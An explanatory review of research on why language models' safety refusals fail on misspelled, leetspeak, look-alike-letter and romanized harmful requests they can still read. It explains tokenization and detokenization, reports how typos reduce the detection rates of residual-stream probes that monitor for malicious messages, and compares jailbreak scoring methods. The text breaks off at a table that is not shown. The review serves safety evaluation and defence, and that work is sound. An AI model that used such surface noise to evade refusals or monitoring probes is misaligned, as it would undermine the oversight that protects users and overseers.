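# Why refusal fails on misspelled and garbled requests that language models can still read

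## What does it mean for refusal to fail while understanding survives?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train their chat models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines for safety reasons. Refusals are often close to stock phrases. Of 144 unexplained refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4o in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

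The same models often stop refusing when a harmful request arrives misspelled, with digits in place of letters, or in another spelling system. Such changes, called *surface noise*, alter how a request is written but leave its meaning recoverable. Direct tests show that models can often still work out what the noisy text means, so a failure to understand it does not fully explain the lost refusals. Explaining how a model can understand a harmful request but not refuse it takes some knowledge of how the model turns text into a reply.

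### From text to reply

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the *tokenizer* cuts it into *tokens*, which are chunks of one or more characters from a fixed vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares fourteen tokenizers whose vocabularies range from 259 to more than 256,000 entries. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector (a long list of numbers) that represents the token. This lookup doesn't give the model the token's spelling, so the model has to learn from data which letters the token contains. Where the tokenizer cuts the text also matters, because the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" if "dogs" is split into "dog" and "s", but not if "dogs" is a single token.

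Most current models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. The method starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always comes out the same way. This standard split is the text's *canonical tokenization*.

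Common words usually become one token and rare words several, but the split also depends on details a human reader would ignore. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts a bare "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) counted 22 distinct tokens across variants of the word with different capitals, leading spaces and punctuation. The model has to learn that all of these sequences mean the same thing.

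After the lookup, every token position has its own vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + attention update + feed-forward update

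This running vector h, one per token position, is the *residual stream*. Information that an early layer computes about a request, such as its language or topic, can stay in the stream for later layers to use.

At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It selects one token, appends it to the text and runs again. The probability of a whole reply y₁, y₂, y₃… to a prompt x is therefore a product:

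P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

This procedure doesn't require a separate step for deciding whether to refuse before writing the answer. A tendency to refuse appears as a high probability for openings like "I'm sorry", and every later token depends on the opening already written.

### Two stages of training

The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict varied text. Even the small research models that Altıntaş and colleagues built were trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text in five languages. Ordinary web text includes typos, slang and improvised spellings, so a model learns from some messy writing before anyone trains it to be safe.

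*Safety fine-tuning* comes after pretraining and is much smaller. Developers continue training the model on example replies, or on human and AI judgements of its replies, until it declines the requests it should. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for instance, requires each example reply to a harmful request to begin with a clear refusal sentence, followed by at least two sentences of explanation. The model therefore learns when to refuse from much narrower training than the pretraining that taught it to read.

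### One question, written eight ways

The table shows a harmless question in its ordinary form and under seven kinds of surface noise.

| Form | The question | Characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | What is the capital of France? | – | – |
| Typos | What is the capitsl of Framce? | change | change |
| Shuffled letters | Waht is the cpatial of Fncrae? | change | change |
| Digits for letters (leetspeak) | Wh4t 15 th3 c4p1t4l 0f Fr4nc3? | change | change |
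| Look-alike letters | Whаt is the cаpitаl of Frаnce? (every "a" is Cyrillic) | change, though a reader cannot see it | change |
| Invisible characters | What is the capital of France? (with zero-width spaces inside the words) | change, though a reader cannot see it | change |
| Romanized spelling | ma hiya 3asimat faransa? (for Arabic ما هي عاصمة فرنسا؟) | change | change |
| Retokenization | What is the capital of France? (cut as Wh·at is the cap·ital of Fr·ance?) | stay the same | change |

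Most of these alterations are among the 68 that Tran (2026) catalogues in *perturber*. They can disturb a model nearly always because a small edit breaks a familiar word into pieces that the model has rarely seen together. Altıntaş and colleagues show that GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "doctor" whole but splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". A tokenizer that works byte by byte is less affected, because it turns "doctor" into six tokens and "doctro" into the same six with the last two swapped.

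Romanized spelling can be informal or follow a fixed scheme. Many Arabic speakers informally type their language in Latin letters, using digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. This spelling, called Arabizi, has no single standard. ITRANS is a fixed scheme for writing Devanagari, the script of Hindi, in plain Latin characters. It turns the Hindi version of the question into "phrAMsa kI rAjadhAnI kyA hai?" Because the scheme is fixed, a researcher who asks a model to convert ITRANS back to Devanagari can check the output against a known correct answer.

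Unlike the other alterations, *retokenization* leaves every character in place and changes only how the text is split into tokens. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "cat" with a space before it. The tokenizer's vocabulary allows that string as one token, as a space plus "cat", as a space plus "c" plus "at", and so on. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. Nobody can produce the alternative splits by typing into an ordinary chat window, since the tokenizer always returns the canonical one, so their value is experimental.

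A typo changes both a word's spelling and how the tokenizer splits it, so either change could cause the model's errors. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) separates the two effects with matched pairs. For example, the tokenizer keeps "young" whole but splits the typo "youneg" into "you" and "neg". The paper compares this typo with the correct spelling split into "y" and "oung", so that the two versions differ in spelling but not in number of tokens.

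Conversely, characters can change while the tokens barely do. Full-width letters (Ｆｒａｎｃｅ) are different characters from ordinary ones, but the tokenizer of the multilingual model XGLM converts them to ordinary letters before it splits the text into tokens. In experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues, the model with that tokenizer lost 7% of its accuracy on questions in full-width letters. Thirteen otherwise identical models with different tokenizers lost between 51% and 73%.

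### The two halves of the puzzle

Refusal fails while understanding survives when a model refuses the clean version of a request but not the noisy version, even though it can still recover the noisy version's meaning. The claim that the model understands the noisy request and the claim that it no longer refuses it need separate evidence.

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) measured both understanding and refusal on harmful requests. To test understanding, which the paper calls *recovery*, Bin Safi showed a model the rewritten request with four candidate meanings and recorded the probability it gave each answer letter. The model wrote no reply, so a refusal could not interfere with the measurement. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, picked the right meaning for Arabizi requests 78.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When given requests as ordinary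 prompts, it refused 94% of those in Arabic script but only about 5% of the same requests in Arabizi.

The two numbers are surprising only in combination. If the model could not read Arabizi, it would rarely refuse because it would not recognize a request it should refuse. Since it reads Arabizi well, it should refuse about as often as it does in Arabic.

Models can also understand retokenized text. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, one model kept 93.4% of its normal performance across 20 benchmarks when the text was split into tokens at random. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, warn against inferring too much from such results. A model that understands retokenized text may still behave differently than it does on the canonical version, and refusal is one of the behaviours that can weaken.

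### What "not refusing" covers

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, its reply can be one of three kinds. *Harmful compliance* gives specific, usable help with the request, and it is the only kind that poses a direct risk of misuse. *Off-topic text* is fluent but about something else. *Unusable text* is empty, garbled or repetitive.

In Bin Safi's experiment, off-topic replies replaced most of the refusals when the requests were written in Arabizi instead of Arabic. Averaged over ten open models, 93.2% of replies to the Arabic requests were refusals. For Arabizi, 25.4% were refusals, 64.2% were off topic and 5.5% were unusable. The remaining 5.0% were on topic, a category that includes safety warnings about the subject as well as harmful compliance. Of all 12,000 replies in the experiment, 548 were on topic, and a second judging model found specific, usable harmful content in 116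 of those. The largest of the ten models has 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so these proportions may not hold for much larger commercial systems.

*Comprehension failure* means a reply that shows the model misread the request, usually by being off-topic. In one example from Maddula (2026), *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, leetspeak turned "step-by-step" into "573p-by-573p", and Mistral 7B took this as a request for an image measuring 573 by 573 pixels. Some kinds of noise cause far more misreadings than others. Maddula counted comprehension failure in 0.67% of replies to requests with invisible characters and in 36.47% of replies to requests with leetspeak and added emoji.

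Such replies complicate the claim that understanding survives, because a model can identify a request's meaning when tested and still misread the same request in an ordinary reply. "Understanding" here therefore means only that the model can recover the meaning in a direct test.

Labels can also mislead in the other direction, when a harmless reply is mistaken for a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judging model had marked as non-harmful. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

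### Looking inside the model

Researchers cannot tell from replies alone whether the model registered that a noisy request was harmful, so they examine the residual stream. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the numbers in a residual-stream vector with a threshold. If a probe can sort harmful from harmless requests that it did not see in training, the vectors carry that information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

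Researchers test whether a model uses information in its residual stream by changing the residual stream vector while the model runs and seeing whether the reply changes. A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a *direction* in that space can track a single property, such as how harmful a request is. Researchers can push the vector along a direction or remove its component in that direction. The *refusal direction* separates harmful from harmless requests, and adding or removing it changes whether the model refuses.

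### The candidate explanations

Three explanations accept that the model can recover the meaning, and they differ on why refusal does not follow.

- *Mismatched generalization* is the hypothesis that abilities from pretraining extend to forms of text that safety training does not reach. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, coined the term and traced the gap to the larger and more diverse data of pretraining.
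- Refusal may rest too heavily on the first words of the reply. If noise makes "I'm sorry" a less likely opening, little in the rest of the reply may pull the model back.
- Tokenization may be at fault. Noise replaces familiar tokens with rare fragments, and refusal may depend on the familiar tokens more than comprehension does.

More than one of these explanations could be true, since a narrow set of training examples could also tie refusal to particular openings or tokens.

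The rival view is that the model fails to read the request. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue for a version of this view, based on tests in 12 languages of models that take both images and text. Two of the models gave fewer unsafe replies in the languages they handled badly, but they rarely refused in those languages either. They were missing the harmful instructions rather than rejecting them, which Malik and colleagues call "safety-by-failure". Their evidence covers whole languages and text inside images, not misspellings, but the same explanation could apply to a model that answers a garbled request with text about something else. Bin Safi points out that safety training on more ways of writing would help if refusal is tied to familiar text, but would do nothing for a model that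 cannot read the request.

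## How do language models read misspelled and scrambled text?

A typo can break a word into several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can use the word. Researchers call this *detokenization*, and it happens mostly in the early and middle layers.

### Reassembling a broken word

Attention only brings in information from earlier positions, so the last piece of a word is the first position where the model can have information about the whole word. If a tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", attention in the first few layers carries information about "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness". The feed-forward sublayers combine that information with the vector already there, which comes to represent the whole word.

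Kaplan, Oren and colleagues tested this account in *From Tokens to Words* (2024), using Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. They took words that normally form a single token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They then compared the vector at the last piece with the lookup vector of every token in the vocabulary. In the middle layers, the closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases. With typos instead (a letter added or deleted, or two neighbours swapped), the figure was about 40%. A typo changes the word's letters as well as breaking it up, which probably explains much of the difference. The test is also strict, since a vector could carry much of a word's meaning without being closest to that exact word.

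Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the feed-forward step. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then deleted the few feed-forward updates in which they could already detect the full word. The share of words they could decode fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had little or no effect. The deletions also made the model's answers less accurate. When they split country names in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Deleting random updates cut this to 74%, and deleting the updates that carried the country's name cut it to 41%.

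Once a model has combined several tokens into a word, it seems to discard information about the individual tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) finds that, in the early layers of two Llama models, the representation at the last position of a multi-token word or name loses this information.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the contributions of attention and the feed-forward step by pairing words that share a piece. Llama 2 reassembles "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reassembles "error" badly from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, so the difference has to come from what attention brings over from the first piece. They copied the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run and measured how similar the late-layer vector became to that of an intact "poor". Across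 6,409 pairs that share the last piece, this closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" (fo·lder) and "food" (fo·od), copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieving a word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter's newer results look more like a calculation than a lookup. When they raised the strength of the feed-forward output from zero to normal, the vector moved smoothly toward that of the intact word, with no sudden jump to a stored word. They found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families.

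Reassembly can fail even when every letter is correct. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicts sensible continuations such as "technology". But when the same word is split into "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet". After just three layers, a simple probe could already rank a successfully reassembled word above a failed one 94% of the time.

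Busigin and Pinter's method only works for words that have a single-token form to compare with, which excludes many technical terms and proper names. Kaplan and colleagues tested such words by inserting the vector from a word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. For 22.6% of multi-token words, no layer's vector produced the right word. The model may still understand some of these words in another way, but it does not seem to combine the tokens of every word into one vector.

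### Reading one letter at a time

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied an extreme case in which every character of a question is its own token. At each layer, they decoded the five closest vocabulary tokens at every position and measured what share of the question's original tokens appeared among them. Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, the share at the best layer was about 96% for Gemma 2 9B, 56% to 71% for Llama 3.2 3B, and 51% to 55% for Qwen2.5 7B.

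The models rely on these rebuilt words. Yang and colleagues removed the component of the residual stream that pointed toward each original token. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal began in the early layers but hardly changed when it began in the late layers, presumably because the model had already used the words by then. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers also made fewer words decodable.

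However, the share of decodable words is a poor predictor of which model reads best. Qwen had the lowest share but lost only 2.3 points of accuracy on the easiest question set, while Llama lost 35.8. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, though, larger models rebuilt more words early and lost less accuracy. Longer words were usually harder to decode. In Qwen, the share fell from 86% for two-letter tokens to 39% for tokens of five or more letters.

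### Spelling and context

People can guess a badly scrambled word from the rest of the sentence. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, do the same. They used words of at least ten letters, kept the first and last letters in place, and scrambled anywhere from none to all of the letters in between. With half of those letters scrambled, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also independently replaced anywhere from none to all of the surrounding words with underscores, which gave 25 combinations of scrambling and missing context.

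The measure was the *cosine similarity* between the vector at the scrambled word's last piece and the vector of the intact word, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, similarity in the final layer was close to 1. With all of them scrambled, it reached only about 0.5. Removing the context made almost no difference at either level of scrambling. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the similarity of heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers, which the paper attributes to the model treating them as unrelated words.

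Scrambling the inner letters of English words rarely makes them ambiguous. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that only about 0.12% of the roughly 1.1 million distinct word forms in the British National Corpus become indistinguishable from another word when the order of their inner letters is ignored, as "form" and "from" do. Context can usually settle even those cases. BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, chose the right candidate in 96.6% of 2.55 million sentences, though the rest of each sentence was in clean text and BERT had to choose only among words with the same letters.

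These results are compatible. Sperduti and Moreo show that context contains the information, while *Word Form Matters* finds that Llama models make little use of it at the position of the scrambled word. That measurement would miss a model that works out the word later in the text.

### How much accuracy survives

Unusual token boundaries alone only slightly reduce strong models' performance. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance when every character was a separate token, only slightly less than it kept when the text was split randomly. Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B, a research model, kept 62.0%. The models that scored higher with normal tokenization also kept more of their performance.

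Models learn to answer such text fluently during fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues found that models with only pretraining often grasp the topic but reply in garbled spelling, as in "I aam glade tio hear". They attribute this to the models treating the odd tokens as misspellings and continuing in the same style. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and replies, the models answer in normal English. At least one behaviour learned in fine-tuning therefore carries over to token splits absent from the training data, and a theory of why refusal fails to carry over has to be consistent with this.

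Changing the characters does much more harm. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) added noise to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One version shuffled all the letters of a word, including the first and last. Another gave each affected word four typos: a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion. A third inserted an invisible character after every visible one. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of five models solved.

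| Model | Clean | All words shuffled | 30% of words with four typos | All words with four typos | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 90.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 94.8 | 71.6 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 35.8 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 94.1 | 40.7 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 59.0 | 0.8 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

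DeepSeek-Reasoner solved nearly as many of the fully shuffled problems as of the clean ones, though a person would find the shuffled text almost unreadable. Shuffling keeps every letter of a word, but typos remove some letters and replace others, which loses information. When only some words have typos, the model can use the intact ones as clues, but it loses those clues as typos spread to more words. Fragmented tokens explain little of the loss in accuracy, since Qwen3 30B solved 91.4% of the clean problems when Zhuo and colleagues fed them in one character at a time.

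Language models do some of their reading while writing the reply. When problems contained invisible characters, Qwen3 30B began about two thirds of its replies by writing out a clean version of the problem. When the copy was correct, it solved 93% of the problems, about as many as in clean text. It solved 28% when the copy had errors and 33% when it wrote no copy. Instructing it to clean up the text first raised overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%. A model may therefore read a noisy prompt better after writing a few sentences than at the start of its reply, where refusals usually come.

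Most people make far fewer than four typos in one word. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, generated more realistic typos in 12 languages, based on each language's keyboard layout and which hand types each key. They tested 18 open models with typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The effect depended on the task. At the 10% rate, the Qwen models' scores barely changed on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from just over 50% to about 45% on reading-comprehension questions. On mathematics problems, which take several steps and so are easier to get wrong after misreading a word, their scores fell from about 40% to 27% at the 70% rate.

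Larger models scored higher in these tests but still lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on instructions improved scores on clean text but sometimes made models more sensitive to typos. Models did better on keyboard-based typos than on random edits of the same kinds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains similar human errors, which would fit the idea that models read best the kinds of noise they have seen before.

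### When the meaning stays but the vectors move

A correct answer does not show that the model processed the noisy text in the same way as the clean text. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) compares how Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B process the two internally. It focuses on probes that companies use to monitor models, which read the residual stream and flag malicious messages before the model replies.

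Researchers first replaced single letters with neighbouring keys, choosing typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. At the affected token, the model's internal vector turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average (cosine similarity 0.73 to 0.56), depending on the model and layer, while its length stayed about the same. Some difference is unavoidable because the typo changes the token, but the angle did not shrink systematically in deeper layers. As a rough comparison, the vectors at the end of two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6 degrees on average in the last layer of the Llama model.

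The effect is local: about ten tokens after the typo, it had fallen below 15% of its original size. In the Llama model, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the final vector by only 4.7 degrees. Changing the closing question mark to a full stop rotated it by 7.9 degrees, because the effect had almost no text left to fade over.

David and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious messages, using 168,440 messages from 29 datasets. About a third were malicious, including harmful requests, scams and attempts to override the model's instructions. The probe's input was one vector from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, taken at the end of the user's message. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless messages raised a false alarm, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages in clean text. The researchers then introduced typos, changed punctuation and misplaced capitals,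 making an average of 3.3 edits per message, mostly near the end. Detection fell to 85.4%. Lowering the threshold to catch the missed messages would also cause more false alarms, so it would not restore the original performance.

A more flexible classifier that read the same vector lost 12.5 points, so the weakness lies in where the probe reads. Probes that read the whole message lost at most 0.5 points. The simplest case shows why. If a probe averages the vectors at *n* positions and noise shifts one of them by *d*, the average changes by only

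shift in the average = d / n

Noise throughout the message removes much of this protection. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, while the single-position probe lost 6.9. Probes that could give more weight to the most informative positions lost about 4.

Retraining the single-position probe on messages with similar errors reduced its loss on the light edits from 12 points to 3.7. Reading further from the typos reduced the loss to 0.6 points, which supports the finding that the disturbance fades with distance. To do this, David and colleagues appended about 30 tokens of neutral text to each message and trained the probe to read at the end of that text, which the system discarded before the model replied. All these scores come from messages similar to the training data. On datasets left out of training, the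 original probe classified only 77.5% of clean messages correctly, so typos are not its only weakness.

The models usually still understood what the user wanted. David and colleagues gave the three models 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts, each in a clean version, a lightly edited version and a version with a typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared 594 pairs of replies to the clean and noisy versions. It judged that the model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of pairs, but that the replies were equivalent in only 76.6%. With light edits, 82% to 96% of replies were equivalent, depending on the model and type of prompt, compared with 50% to 76% with heavy noise. Replies to harmless prompts changed too. When asked for the capital of "Crance", for example, Llama 3.1 said the user probably meant France before it answered Paris.

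A model can therefore read a garbled message correctly even when its internal states differ from those for clean text, and a classifier fitted to clean text can fail on that message. Refusal could fail in a similar way if safety fine-tuning ties it to the vectors that clean requests produce. The probe results do not establish this, because a probe is a separate classifier and the model's own refusals may depend on other positions and information.

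The refusals in the same experiment were more stable than the probe's scores might suggest. Of 294 pairs of replies to harmful prompts, 27 differed in whether the model refused. The model refused only the noisy prompt in 12 of those pairs and only the clean prompt in the other 15, mostly under heavy noise. The judge did not grade how useful the 15 replies to those noisy prompts were, so they did not necessarily provide harmful help. The net loss of three refusals is too small to establish a general shift toward compliance.

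## How often does refusal fail under noise, and how should that be measured?

The measured failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In one experiment with leetspeak requests, almost 40% of replies were not safe responses, but only 2.4% gave harmful help. In nearly all the others in that 40%, the model had misread the request.

### Outcomes and rates

Suppose a researcher sends N harmful requests to a model and sorts the replies into four groups:

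- *H*: harmful compliance.
- *S*: safe responses. The model understood the request but gave no such help. It may have refused, given a warning or offered a safe alternative.
- *C*: comprehension failures.
- *U*: unclear replies, such as empty or garbled ones.

Three rates follow from these counts:

harmful compliance rate = H / N

comprehension failure rate = C / N

compliance among understood requests = H / (H + S)

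A fourth quantity compares two versions of the same requests:

drop in refusal = refusal rate on clean text − refusal rate on noisy text

The harmful compliance rate is the best guide to the risk of misuse, but it can fall just because the model cannot read the text. The drop in refusal can overstate that risk because it counts a refusal that turns into off-topic text the same as one that turns into harmful help. In Bin Safi's tests with romanized Arabic, off-topic text was far more common than harmful help.

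The compliance rate among requests the model understands comes closest to measuring how often it can read a request and still fails to refuse it. But noise changes which requests the model understands. If only short, simple requests stay readable, the clean and noisy rates describe different sets of requests.

### Why a refused-or-not score misleads

Early studies of attacks on safety training often counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that this method can exaggerate the danger. They tried to reproduce a finding that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, but when they read the full replies, most were incoherent or empty of content.

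Their alternative, the StrongREJECT score, measures how useful a reply would be to someone with a harmful goal. A judging model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. A vague reply rated 2 for specific and 3 for convincing gets (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375. A search for refusal phrases would count the same reply as a complete success.

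Souly and colleagues checked both methods against five people's ratings of 1,361 replies. On the same scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated the harm by 0.484 on average and StrongREJECT by 0.012. Phrase matching also tended to rank attack methods in the wrong order. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, compared with 0.846 for StrongREJECT.

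The negative correlation suggests that the methods that suppress refusals best also make the answers worse. To test this separately from a model's willingness to answer, Souly and colleagues sent altered harmful requests to Dolphin, whose developers had removed its safety training, and altered harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. Refusals were not expected in either case, so any loss of quality had to come from the alteration. Across 37 methods, those that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful and GPT-4o's less accurate. Many of the methods did not involve surface noise, but Souly and colleagues identify unusual encodings as especially likely to damage the answers.

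A researcher who counts only harmful replies can credit safety training when the model simply could not read the request. StrongREJECT has the same problem, because a refusal and an off-topic reply both score about zero. That scoring is reasonable for measuring how useful a reply is to an attacker, but it cannot show whether the model still refuses when the text is noisy.

Even among methods that look for harmful content, the choice of judge matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on two sets of replies. On the first set, the best judge, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, and StrongREJECT matched them 89.5% of the time. The second set contained 330 substantive replies and no refusals, and people labeled 73 of the replies as successful attacks. The JailbreakBench judge matched the human labels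 on 85.5% of this set, but people had labeled more than a third of the replies it marked as successes as unsuccessful. Noisy requests produce many ambiguous replies like these.

### One set of requests in seven forms

Maddula sorted replies into all four groups. The study started with 300 harmful requests, 50 in each of six categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. A script rewrote each request in six other forms, and five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered every version once, giving 10,500 replies. A simple rule labelled short refusals as safe responses, and a large judging model labelled the rest.

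The table gives the results in percent. The last two columns follow from Maddula's counts.

| Form | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Compliance among understood requests | Harmful compliance without Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| Emoji added | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 | 20.3 | 0.7 |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 | 18.1 | 6.4 |
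| Leetspeak and emoji | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Encoded text | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Invisible characters | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 | 17.3 | 0.9 |
| Leetspeak, look-alikes and emoji | 2.4 | 62.4 | 34.5 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

The leetspeak row shows how a two-way score can mislead in either direction. Leetspeak mainly changed how many requests the models misread. Replies outside the "safe" column rose from 23.1% to 39.6%, so a researcher who counted them all as failures would conclude that leetspeak made the models less safe. One who counted only harmful compliance would conclude that it made them much safer, because that rate fell from 22.87% to 2.40%.

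Maddula also compared the models' replies to the same request in different forms. The models gave 343 harmful replies to clean requests. When those requests were written in leetspeak, the same models misread 242, responded safely to 67 and still complied with 26. The other eight replies were unclear.

The reverse change matters most for the puzzle, but it was rare. The models complied with 36 leetspeak requests, including 10 where the same model had not complied with the clean version. That is about 0.9% of the 1,157 opportunities for such a change. With look-alike letters, the change happened in 46 of 1,157 cases, or 4.0%. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with noise. Models choose their words partly at random, and Maddula sampled only one reply per request, so a second try with clean text might also have turned some safe responses into harmful ones.

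### One model drives the average

Mistral 7B complied with 273 of the 300 clean requests, which means it produced most of the 343 harmful replies on its own. The other four models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Meta's Llama family, complied with 36, 22, 2 and 10. Without Mistral, the clean rate is therefore

(36 + 22 + 2 + 10) / (4 × 300) = 70 / 1,200 = 5.8%

The same calculation gives 8 / 1,200 = 0.7% for requests with emoji and 11 / 1,200 = 0.9% for those with invisible characters. The average over all five models does not show this fall because Mistral complied even more often with emoji requests (98.67%) and nearly as often with invisible-character requests (82.33%). The four models misread almost none of the requests in these two forms, so they were giving more safe responses.

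Mistral also distorts the figure for understood requests, making models appear far more cautious on leetspeak. Across all five models, compliance with understood requests fell from 22.9% on clean text to 3.8% on leetspeak. Much of that fall occurred because Mistral, the least safe model, misread 253 of its 300 leetspeak requests and so contributed very little to the second figure. Of its 47 other replies, 25 were harmful compliance, so it complied with at least 53% of the leetspeak requests it understood, compared with 91% on clean text. For the other four models, the rate fell from 5.8% to about 1.2%.

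A change in wording, rather than noise, may explain the fall in compliance for emoji and invisible characters. In both forms, Maddula's script also put the request inside a question that began with "How to". A harmless request such as "Write a recipe for bread" would become "How to write a recipe for bread with tool?" in the invisible-character version. The look-alike version had no such frame, and the four models complied with it slightly more often than with clean text (6.4%). However, the frame's effect wasn't tested separately, because no version had the frame without the noise. Four of the six altered forms also combined emoji with another change, so the effects of the two can't be measured separately.

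The study has no harmless control requests either. If the models also decline harmless questions in leetspeak, some of their safe responses are reactions to odd text in general rather than to harm. Harmless controls would also show whether models misread harmful requests more often than other text of the same difficulty.

The labels are least reliable for the noisiest text. A human annotator agreed with the automatic label on 93 of 100 randomly chosen replies, but on only 19 of the 29 "comprehension failures" checked in the leetspeak, encoded and mixed forms. The annotator judged six of the others safe, two unclear and two harmful, so the true rate of misreading is probably lower than the table shows. The two harmful replies matter more, because the automatic judge found only 74 harmful replies in these three forms and labelled 2,048 as comprehension failures. If 2 in 29 of those were harmful,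 the judge would have missed about 140 harmful replies. Two cases are far too few to support that estimate, but they show that a small rate of labelling error can substantially change a low harmful compliance rate.

Larger models may misread less. Maddula also tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B but reported it separately because part of its run used different settings. The model misread 12 of 300 leetspeak requests and responded safely to 282. It complied with 5, compared with 3 on clean text, a small change given that it could read nearly all the requests.

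### Results for larger commercial models

The SORRY-Bench benchmark allows a similar comparison for commercial models. It contains 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, with each request rewritten in 20 ways. Six of these change the writing style, for example by adding misspellings, slang or role play. The other 14 use persuasion, ciphers or translation.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested all 20 styles on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and on small open models. The table gives the average percentage of requests that each model fulfilled, as scored by the benchmark's own judging model.

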